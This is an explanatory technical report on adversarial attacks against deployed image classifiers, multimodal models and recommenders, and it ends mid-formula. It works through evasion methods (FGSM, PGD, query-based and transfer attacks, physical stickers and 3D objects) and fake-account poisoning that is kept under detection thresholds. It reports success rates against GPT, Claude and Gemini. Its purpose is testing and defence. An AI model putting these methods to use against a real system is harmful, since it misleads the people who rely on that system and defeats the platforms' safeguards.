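# Attacks from outside on deployed vision and recommender models: evasion, extraction, manipulation and how to test for them

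## Who attacks a deployed model from outside, and with what access?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. Many of these attacks do not require breaking into a system, because image classifiers and recommenders routinely take in material from strangers, such as street scenes, uploaded photographs, clicks and ratings, which an attacker can shape to cause errors or manipulate the results. Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns, and it is the usual way to manipulate what a recommender shows to other people.

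Research on these attacks predates today's neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, traces evasion to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to 2004 work on spam filters. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to compute evasion attacks efficiently, and the literature grew quickly afterwards.

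Outsiders have no part in building or running the model. *SoK* (2026), a systematization of knowledge about attackers who collude, lists eight parties to a machine-learning product, including the suppliers of data, code and pre-trained models, the company that deploys the service, and the client who uses it. An outsider is at most a client. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign to fool a car's vision model is not even that, since the client is the car's owner.

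### What the models compute

An image classifier receives a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel in each colour channel. Its parameters, fixed during training, turn the grid into one score per class. A softmax function then usually converts the scores z into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, using the formula p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the class with the largest value becomes the label. Nothing in this arithmetic checks that the image belongs to any of the classes, so a road-sign classifier that receives a photograph of a sandwich still returns a distribution over road signs.

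An object detector outputs a list of boxes around the objects it finds, each with coordinates, a class and a confidence value. The software then discards boxes below a confidence threshold and merges those that overlap. An attacker can try to make the detector miss an object, assign it the wrong class or report one that is not there. Vassilev and colleagues consider detectors harder to attack than classifiers, because the attack has to work in several boxes of different scales.

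A recommender scores pairs of users and items. In matrix factorization, a classic method, training assigns each user u a vector p_u and each item i a vector q_i, and the predicted interest of the user in the item is their product, p_u · q_i. Sorting the items by that score and keeping the best k gives the list that the user sees. Large platforms split the work, because they cannot afford to run an expensive model on every item. X (2026) has published code for its For You feed that collects posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere, and ranks them all with a transformer, a type of neural network, adapted from the language model Grok-1. According to documentation of the code on Mintlify, the system predicts 14 kinds of engagement for each post, from likes to blocks. A ranking formula then has to weigh such predictions against each other. In the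 code that the same platform released earlier, as Twitter, the formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

### Where the model sits in a product

A deployed model is one part of a larger system. A sensor or an upload form supplies the input, preprocessing resizes or recompresses it, the model computes scores, and a decision rule turns the scores into an action. The product logs what happened, and some of the logs may become training data for the next version.

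In a car, the camera sends frames to a detector, which draws boxes around the objects in each one. Other software tracks those boxes from frame to frame, predicts how other road users will move and plans a path, and a controller works the brakes. A photo-sharing site has a shorter chain. It might delete an upload when the classifier's score for a banned category exceeds 0.95, publish it when the score is below 0.5, and send anything in between to a human reviewer. These thresholds matter to an attacker as much as the model does. Lowering a score from 0.97 to 0.90 doesn't change the label, but the site then sends the photo to a reviewer instead of deleting it.

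Retraining turns the chain into a loop. Both business examples in NIST's draft outline of security controls for predictive AI (2026) have such a loop. A company updates its predictor of machine failures based on the maintenance the machines turned out to need, and an employer updates its résumé screener after interviews and hires. Recommenders are an extreme case because their users supply most of the data that goes into the loop, adding to it with every click.

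### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Without one, an attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal) is meaningless. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that rates obtained under different threat models or goals cannot be compared, because a patch that makes a robot fumble poses a different risk from a hidden trigger that makes it obey an attacker.

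An attacker's goal can be untargeted, meaning any wrong answer will do, or targeted, meaning the model must give a particular wrong answer. The attacker may also want to affect the larger system that uses the model. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a vehicle as a machine with a fixed set of states, such as lane keeping, parking and stopped, and an attacker who wants to force it into one of them. In one case, the attacker wants the vehicle to stop, and the best policy is to make the vision model perceive a minor obstacle, with little regard to which one.

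**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker has only its outputs, or nothing at all. Few outsiders have white-box access, but testers assume it to find out how a model fares in the worst case. Grey-box access lies between the two, and papers define it differently, so readers have to check what each one assumes the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. The cyber-physical paper uses it for an attacker who knows every state of the vehicle but little about the models in it.

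Public information often fills part of the gap. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that anyone with a crawler can collect ratings from Amazon and Yelp. X's engineers announced the release of the For You code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and an update in May added pre-trained model files and a script that runs retrieval and ranking from end to end. Anyone can now experiment on a model related to the live system. This model is well suited to be a surrogate, which is a model the attacker owns and uses as a stand-in for the target. The Knight First Amendment Institute had already named gaming as a possible risk of Twitter's earlier release, but it also observed that platforms change their ranking weights often, so published weights become outdated.

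Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, of the model's parameters, of the inputs at the time of use, and of the source code; query access to the model; and "label limit", a restriction under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. Controlling the parameters or source code normally requires an insider or a corrupted supplier. Outsiders can use inputs and queries, and also training data if the product learns from its users.

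**Budget.** The NIST taxonomy has no separate heading for budget, but a description of capability is of little use without it, because an attacker with ten fake accounts and one with ten thousand have the same capability. How budget is measured depends on the attack. For digital images, it is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change to the input that a test allows under a stated measure of size. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8 under the maximum norm, no value may change by more than 8. For extraction, budget is the number of queries, which cost money on a paid service.

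An attacker's budget against a recommender is the number of fake users and the number of interactions each may have. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes an attack designed for an attacker who can inject only one fake user. The need to avoid detection limits the attacker further. Fake users who differ greatly from normal ones are easy to detect, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022), so the attacker cannot give them whatever ratings would help most. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) notes that attackers often register only a few accounts on each hijacked computer to escape detection by IP address.

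A company can start filling in the four parts for its own product with the questions in *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing such risks. These include how easily an attacker could alter inputs digitally or by placing a physical object in front of a sensor, what checks the product runs on incoming data, and how easily the attacker could get data resembling the training set.

### The NIST taxonomy

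Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive AI, which includes classifiers and recommenders, by the stage at which they happen and the property they violate. An availability breakdown denies other users timely and reliable access to the service. An integrity violation makes the model produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted or proprietary information.

Evasion violates a model's integrity at deployment time. Poisoning happens at training time and can violate either integrity or availability. A few well-placed examples may change the answer on one chosen input, which violates integrity, while a large amount of bad data may ruin the model for everyone, which violates availability. Privacy attacks happen after deployment, and most are used to learn about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record.

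Vassilev and colleagues also list extraction under privacy, with the identifier NISTAML.031. They explain that their field has come to use "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as secrets about people, where traditional computer security would speak of confidentiality, and they call extraction a model privacy attack. They also point out that extraction is often only a step, because an attacker who has recovered the architecture and parameters can use them to mount stronger attacks.

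Recommenders fit the taxonomy less neatly. It is presented as covering every type of data, but its list of common types (images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables) omits clicks and ratings. A fake-profile attack, which older papers call shilling, is plainly data poisoning because it uses invented users to poison a recommender. The closest subtype is targeted poisoning, but that term covers changed predictions on a small number of samples, whereas a seller using fake profiles wants one product to rise in as many people's lists as possible.

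The taxonomy is voluntary guidance. NIST is now mapping the taxonomy's attack classes to the security controls that organizations already use. It renamed this project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) in October 2026. The renaming did not change earlier documents.

### Three attackers compared

| | Person with a sticker | Rival of a paid image-labelling service | Seller with fake accounts |
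|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | The car fails to recognize a stop sign and drives on | A model that labels images as the service does | The seller's product appears in many users' top-k lists |
| **Knowledge** | Usually nothing about the car's model; perhaps a surrogate | The service's documentation and its answers | Public ratings and reviews; sometimes published code |
| **Capability** | Alters one object in front of the camera | Submits chosen images and keeps the answers | Makes accounts click, rate and review |
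| **Budget** | A small part of the sign, without alarming passers-by | Query fees and rate limits | The number of accounts and of actions per account |
| **NIST class** | Evasion (integrity) | Model extraction (privacy) | Data poisoning (integrity) |

Unlike the other two attackers, the rival leaves the service giving correct answers to everyone, and each of its queries taken alone may look like ordinary business. The harm comes from what the rival does with the collected answers. The other two need the product to do something wrong to a third person, so their attacks also depend on parts of the system beyond the model. The sticker has to work at many distances and angles and in changing light, and the fake accounts have to survive until their ratings reach the training set.

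### Changing one input, or changing what the model learns

The person with the sticker and the seller differ in a way that the table does not bring out. Let f be a classifier with parameters θ, x an image and y its true label. The vision attacker looks for a small change δ such that

f_θ(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The parameters θ stay as the company trained them. The seller works on the parameters themselves. Let D be the genuine data, F a set of fake profiles and t the product to promote. The hit ratio HR_k(t) is the share of genuine users whose top-k recommendations contain t. The seller chooses F so as to

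maximize HR_k(t) under θ′, where θ′ = train(D ∪ F) and |F| ≤ m.

Here m is the largest number of fake users the seller can add, and θ′ depends on the seller's choice. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) states that the attack therefore happens during training and can succeed only after the model has trained on the fake users.

A sticker affects the cars that pass it and stops working when somebody peels it off. Fake ratings change recommendations even for people who never interacted with the fake accounts, and deleting those accounts does not undo the effect until the company retrains the model without their data. The seller also has trouble judging whether the attack is working, since the result of today's clicks may show only after the next update, mixed with the effects of everything genuine users did in the meantime. A tester can study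 the sticker on a frozen copy of the model, but a test of fake profiles has to include retraining.

Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. In the real cases they collect, the attackers relied on operators continually updating their models with newly received data. Recommenders are normally updated this way, and anyone with an account can contribute data. This largely explains why poisoning dominates research on recommenders while evasion dominates research on vision.

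The division is not strict. A photo service that retrains on its users' uploads is open to poisoning. Some recommenders use an item's picture or description to rank it, so a seller can attempt evasion by editing the listing.

### Testing the model and testing the system

A model-level test measures one model's outputs on attacked inputs, such as the share of altered photographs in which a detector misses the stop sign. A system-level evaluation tests whether the attack causes harm through the whole product, including its other components and its operators. *SoK* (2022), a systematization of research on self-driving car security, draws the line at driving behaviour: a component-level evaluation leaves out tracking, prediction and planning, while a system-level one includes them and lets the car's movements change what the camera records next. For a recommender, a model-level test reports the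 hit ratio after retraining, while a system-level evaluation also covers the platform's fraud detection and the staff who investigate suspicious accounts. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that work on adversarial machine learning often stops at the model or its pipeline, where a changed classification already counts as a vulnerability. It proposes judging an attack by whether it defeats an objective of the whole system in operation.

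## How does an attacker make an image classifier give the wrong answer?

An evasion attacker with white-box access can calculate the change δ to an image x using the same tools that engineers use to train the model. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the true label y. The usual loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax value for y. The attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image to increase that loss:

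maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, with every value in x + δ between 0 and 1.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so one brightness level in an 8-bit image is 1/255. The notation ‖δ‖∞ means the maximum norm of δ. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and minimizes L(θ, x + δ, t) instead. Attackers use the loss because it responds to small changes in the image, whereas the predicted label stays the same until it suddenly switches, without showing which small changes help.

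In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to the image, measured by its Euclidean length, that would make the classifier give that label. Because an exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, they used an optimizer called L-BFGS to minimize a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They searched for a weight at which the classifier gave the wrong label. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not see the difference between the altered images and the originals. The drawback was that the optimization took a lot of computation for each image.

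### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry g_i for each pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. For a small change,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i.

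The budget limits each δ_i separately, so the attacker can maximize the sum term by term. The best δ_i is +ε where g_i is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives

δ = ε · sign(g),

which raises the approximate loss by ε Σ_i |g_i|. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields g in one pass. The attacker then clips any value that has left the valid range, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes so that the result is still an image. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for t and subtracts ε times its sign. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as one step of gradient descent on the loss for t.

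Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. A simple softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. With ε = 0.007, the method also made the classifier GoogLeNet label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. That ε matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values.

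### Many small steps

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image x to approximate the loss, and this approximation holds only near x. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the error rate on ImageNet stayed around 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels, probably because the approximation is poor further from x.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The standard reference is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) by Madry and colleagues. The procedure is as follows:

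1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and clip to the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the image with the highest loss.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

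x_{t+1} = clip(Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)))),

where Π is the projection back into the budget. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the 0–255 scale, ε is 8 and α is 2. If the attack starts from the original image and the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel can come back down, which FGSM does not allow.

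Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran ten steps of PGD against ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on 500 images it had labelled correctly. With ε = 4/255, the attack made the model mislabel all 500. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, it succeeded on 99.4%. An attacker who has an ordinary classifier's parameters can therefore make it mislabel almost any image.

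Multimodal models with public weights are vulnerable to the same attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) applied untargeted PGD to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, which answer questions about images. Llama was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly with larger perturbations. This suggests that accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to robustness, although a model with lower initial accuracy also has less accuracy to lose.

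### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes a score w · x + b and chooses between two labels according to its sign. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose that the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001 and that ε is 2/255, or two brightness levels. The gradient of the score is simply w, so the attacker adds ε · sign(w), and the score rises by

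ε Σ_i |w_i| = (2/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 1.18.

Each input contributes less than 0.00001 to this total on average, but all the contributions have the same sign. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, a rise of 1.18 can take the score from −0.5 to 0.68 and the probability from 38% to 66%, which changes the label.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because most of the contributions cancel when each pixel moves up or down by ε at random. If all weights are equal in size, the typical change is ε × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.003, which is 388 times smaller than the change the attacker causes. A classifier can therefore label a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on an image with less visible changes.

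Goodfellow and colleagues give a general formula in which the score can move by εmn, where ε is the limit on the change to each pixel, m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. If ε and m stay the same, the possible change in the score grows with the size of the image. An image of 32 × 32 pixels with the same mean weight would allow a change of only 0.024. A model with more inputs may have smaller weights, however, so the possible change does not always grow. They confirmed the effect on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, whose error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

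Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though non-linear, are vulnerable to adversarial examples because their components behave in a largely linear way. Designers choose such components because they make networks easier to train, but a single linear step is enough to fool the resulting networks. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme non-linearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. In a control experiment, training a network on digits with random noise left its error rate under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at 86–90%, about the same as without the noise, which supports the distinction between noise and attack.

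The linear explanation shows how a small change can have a large effect, but not what the change consists of. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that it consists of patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, whether or not people notice it. An attacker can therefore replace the faint patterns of one class with those of another without changing the shapes that people look at. On this account, the patterns do distinguish the classes, and the classifier's answer is wrong only because people define the classes by other features.

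The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the patterns an attack adds to images carry real information. The researchers altered images so that a classifier assigned them to a different class, then relabelled each image with that class, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new model trained on these images classified ordinary, unaltered images well above chance. It could only have learned to do this from the patterns the attack had added.

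The two explanations are partly compatible but suggest different remedies. If linearity is the cause, less linear networks should help. If the cause is predictive patterns in the data, any accurate classifier will tend to learn them, so changing the network will not be enough and developers have to restrict what the model relies on.

Wang and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 classifiers, one ordinary and one hardened by adversarial training, a defence that trains the model on attacked images. PGD images made on the ordinary classifier fooled the hardened one in 0.4% of cases, and images made on the hardened classifier fooled the ordinary one in 5.6%. The two networks had largely different weaknesses despite sharing an architecture, which is consistent with the view that what a model has learned matters more than how it is built. However, images made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other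 ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time, less than one would expect if all four relied on the same hidden patterns. PGD may exploit quirks of the one network as well as patterns that the networks share.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker without the model's parameters cannot compute the gradient, but can estimate it if the labelling service returns a probability for every class. The attacker calculates the loss, −log p_y, from the returned probabilities, changes the image slightly, queries again and measures how much the loss changed. Raising and lowering each pixel value once would take 301,056 queries to estimate one gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image, which is far too many for most purposes.

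A cheaper method changes all the pixels at once in a random direction u. For a small step σ,

[L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ ≈ u · g.

The attacker multiplies u by this number and averages the results over m random directions. If the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average approaches g as m grows. The attacker then uses this average in place of the true gradient in PGD.

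Each step takes 2m queries, so 100 steps with m = 50 directions take 10,000 queries for one image. The number in a real attack depends on the budget, the image and the goal, since producing a particular wrong label is usually harder than producing any wrong label. If the service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, a small σ may produce no visible change, and a larger σ makes the estimate less accurate.

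### Following the boundary with labels alone

A photo site that only accepts or rejects an upload returns a label and no score. Most small changes to an image leave the label the same, so an attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker does learn something at the decision boundary, the set of images where a tiny change flips the label.

The attacker starts with an image that already gets a label the attacker wants. For a targeted attack, this can be a real photograph of the target class. The attacker blends it with the image to be misclassified and uses binary search to find the blend at which the label changes. Ten queries locate that point to about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

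The attacker queries the model with copies of the boundary image, each with a small random change. The attacker then averages the changes, adding those that give the wrong label and subtracting those that give the right one, to estimate the direction that leads away from the boundary into the region of wrong answers. The attacker steps in that direction and searches back towards the original image for a new boundary point, which should be closer to the original. The attacker repeats these steps until the image is within the change budget or the queries run out.

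Unlike PGD, which searches for a wrong label while staying within the budget, a boundary attack starts with an image that already gets the wrong label and shrinks the change until it fits the budget. An attacker who stops early therefore has an image that fools the classifier but may look obviously altered. If each round uses 100 random copies and ten halvings, 50 rounds take 5,500 queries. As with the score-based attack, the service receives a long run of nearly identical images, which query monitoring can look for.

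### Transferring an attack from a surrogate

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot see the output of the car's model. The attacker can design the sticker using a surrogate, either a public model or a copy made by extraction, and hope that it transfers to the car's model. This takes no queries to the target, but the attacker cannot check beforehand whether the sticker will work.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target for one image |
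|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | The target's parameters | None, because the attacker runs a copy |
| Score-based | A probability for each class | 2m per step; 10,000 in the example above |
| Label-only | The final label | 110 per round and 5,500 in total in the example above |
| Transfer | A surrogate that resembles the target | None |

Transferring an attack from another model is much less reliable than attacking the target itself. The 2.8% figure between ordinary classifiers came from plain PGD with ε = 4/255. Wang and colleagues also tried six attacks designed for transfer, and the best of them averaged 14.3%. At ε = 16/255, plain PGD reached 6.2% and the best of the six averaged 71.9%, but that attack's average fell to 11.7% when it had to produce one particular wrong label.

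Wang and colleagues argue that untargeted tests at 16/255, which are common in the literature, overstate transfer because a distortion of that size can degrade accuracy without exploiting any shared weakness. They point out that plain PGD reached 78.5% against ordinary classifiers when they used a hardened surrogate. The size of the distortion alone cannot explain this, since PGD with the same budget reached only 6.2% from the ordinary surrogate. The distinction between distortion and shared weakness matters more to a researcher than to an attacker, who benefits from the error in either case.

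Attackers improve transfer mainly by keeping the change from fitting one surrogate too closely. They can optimize against several surrogates at once, crop or recolour the image at every step, or carry over part of each gradient to the next step, a technique called momentum. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of some of these techniques on an attack against three commercial models. The attack succeeded 60% of the time on average with momentum and 38% without it. With one surrogate instead of three, it succeeded only 6% of the time on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

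### Attacks on commercial multimodal models

A company can use GPT, Claude or Gemini as an image classifier by asking it what a picture shows. In a typical model of this kind, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which the language model processes together with the question. The parameters of GPT, Claude and Gemini are secret, but attackers can use public encoders as surrogates, notably CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

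These models have no fixed list of classes, so the attacker usually chooses a target image x_t instead of a target label, and solves

minimize Σ_m D(f_m(x + δ), f_m(x_t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f_m is the m-th surrogate encoder and D measures the distance between two encodings. If the attack transfers, people still see the original picture while the commercial model describes something like the target.

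Early attempts rarely worked. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that the changes in failed attacks were spread almost uniformly over the image and lacked recognizable detail. Around 20% of the responses contained vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Their method, M-Attack, takes a random crop covering at least half the image at each of 300 steps and moves the crop's encoding towards the target's. This builds up details of the target in different parts of the image. When they matched whole images instead, the similarity on the surrogates was highest but the success rate on the commercial models was lowest, as one would expect if the changes fit the surrogates too closely.

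Later attacks refine the matching. Yuan and colleagues focus on fine detail in the encodings. They also smooth the gradient before each step because they consider its fine-grained part specific to the surrogate. Jia, Qin and colleagues match groups of image patches, give less weight to groups without a good counterpart, and vary brightness and colour balance during the optimization. They use five surrogates (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026).

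All three teams measured success in a similar way. The commercial model describes both the altered image and the target image, and a language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1.

| Test | Budget | Similarity that counts as success | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 16/255 | Above 0.3 | GPT-4o 95%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 78%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29% |
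| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | 16/255 | Above 0.5 | GPT-5.4 44.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 50.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 76.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, August 2026 | 16/255 | At least 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol 61.4%, Claude Opus 5 75.6%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.2% |

The rows do not show a trend, because both the attacks and the thresholds changed. Yuan and colleagues provide a better comparison by rerunning M-Attack on newer models. The attack fooled Claude Opus 4.6 more easily than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeding on 49.2% of images compared with 29%, even though their threshold was stricter than in the earlier test. Its success rate against GPT-5.4 was 23.4%, far below the 95% for GPT-4o, but the stricter threshold may account for part of that drop. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also found no improvement in robustness between two Claude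 versions, with attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

Extra reasoning hardly helps models resist these attacks. When Yuan and colleagues switched on the reasoning modes of their three main targets and reran four attacks, no success rate moved by as much as four percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the models reason in text, after the same vision components have processed the image. The open model Gemma 3 27B was the one notable exception to the general vulnerability. It described the target in only 28% of the cases Yuan and colleagues tried, compared with 57–87% for the other open models.

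The high success rates depend on a large perturbation budget. Li and colleagues' success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% at 16/255 to 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was only 5% at 8/255. The rates also depend on what counts as success, since a similarity of 0.5 means roughly that the two descriptions share a main subject. When Li and colleagues labelled each target image with several keywords, GPT-4o's descriptions under M-Attack matched at least one keyword in 82% of cases but all of them in just 13%. The attack therefore often made the model report something from the target image but rarely made it describe the whole scene.

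A description that names the wrong subject would often be enough to mislead a product that uses it to sort or filter images. The attacker's task is even easier if any wrong answer will do. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 29.54% for targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong answer, and 63.99% for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer, apparently on closed-source models.

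Small samples add some uncertainty. Jia and colleagues' attack averaged 85.5% against six commercial models on 100 image pairs, but 75.0% against the same models on 1,000 pairs. The teams that designed the attacks produced all of these figures, using images of 224 × 224 pixels and a plain request for a description.

### Transfer between systems with similar defences

Wang and colleagues tested whether a hardened component protects a classifier when attackers do not know exactly which component it uses. They kept the rest of each system the same and swapped the hardened part. All results below are for untargeted attacks with ε = 4/255.

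Wang and colleagues got their most striking results with purifiers, which clean an image before the classifier receives it. Some purifiers blur or compress the image, while others add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Wang and colleagues placed eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. They then ran PGD through a ninth, a fast diffusion purifier called DDIM, averaging the gradient over several runs because the purifier is random. The resulting images fooled the other eight systems 58.0% to 96.2% of the time, with an average of 79.5%. Images made by running PGD without a purifier fooled them 16.5% of the time on average.

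The attacker in this test did not know the purifier but had the exact classifier behind it. Wang and colleagues reply that sharing the classifier does not guarantee that an attack transfers. When they used a simple blurring filter as the surrogate purifier, the images fooled a system with DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, only 7.4% of the time. The choice of surrogate purifier therefore matters, but the test did not measure how well the attack would work if the attacker also had to guess the classifier. The success rate could be much lower in that case, since plain PGD transferred poorly between ordinary classifiers at the same budget.

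Attacks transferred less often between adversarially trained classifiers. PGD images made using one of them fooled a different one 5.8% of the time on average. This rate is low partly because these classifiers are hard to fool at all. Even an attacker with full access succeeded on only 14–42% of images.

The pattern was clearer for hardened vision encoders, which Wang and colleagues tested each in a LLaVA system with the same language model. An attacker who made images using only the public FARE encoder, which is hardened, caused wrong answers in 11.6% of cases on the system with SimCLIP, another hardened encoder. An attacker with full access to the SimCLIP system caused them in 12.8%. Images made on the ordinary CLIP encoder succeeded in at most 0.6% of cases against any of the hardened encoders.

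## Do these attacks work on real objects seen through a camera?

An attacker at the roadside can put a printed object in a camera's view but cannot set the pixel values, which change slightly from frame to frame. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier when photographed almost straight on with a phone. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports that later studies found such images often stopped working after minor changes in viewpoint.

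A camera captures less detail from farther away. A sign 75 cm wide might cover 300 pixels from 5 m away and only 30 from 50 m, so any fine pattern blurs. A sign turned 60° away from the camera appears half as wide. Sun and shade change its brightness and tint. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and Athalye and colleagues found that colours also varied between copies from the same 3D-printing process. The camera also adds noise, adjusts the exposure and compresses the picture.

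### Optimizing over random transformations

Athalye and colleagues included these changes in the optimization itself, a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT). Let x be the original surface pattern of an object, x′ the attacker's version, and r a random transformation that turns a pattern into the image the classifier receives. Each r has its own distance, angle, lighting and noise. To make the classifier report label t, the attacker solves

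minimize over x′: E_{r∼R} [ L(θ, r(x′), t) + λ · d(r(x′), r(x)) ].

Here R is the distribution of transformations the attacker expects, E is the average over that distribution, and L is the loss for label t. The second term keeps the change hard to notice. In it, d measures how different the two images look to a person, and λ sets the term's weight.

To estimate the average, the attacker samples a batch of transformations at each step, computes the gradient for each one and moves the pattern in the average direction. This also works for solid objects. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's texture plus a constant, so the attacker can compute the gradient for the texture directly. Athalye and colleagues averaged across 40 renderings per step.

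Averaging the loss over viewpoints favours patterns that work fairly well from every angle. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.7 from both. With the loss −log p, the first has an average loss of 2.31 and the second 0.36, so the attacker chooses the second even though it is weaker from the front.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a standard ImageNet classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, the classifier labeled the turtle a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. It also labeled a printed baseball an espresso, the intended wrong class, in 59 of 100 photographs. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes this as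 perhaps the first work to put adversarial textures on complex 3D shapes.

The attackers had the classifier's parameters and knew roughly what conditions to expect. Making an attack work in a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object.

### Patches, posters and printed glasses

A patch attack gives up on inconspicuous changes. The attacker may print anything within a small area and leaves the rest of the scene alone. If m_r is a mask equal to 1 where the patch appears under transformation r and 0 elsewhere, the attacker looks for a patch p that solves

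minimize over p: E_{x,r} [ L(θ, (1 − m_r) ⊙ x + m_r ⊙ r(p), t) ],

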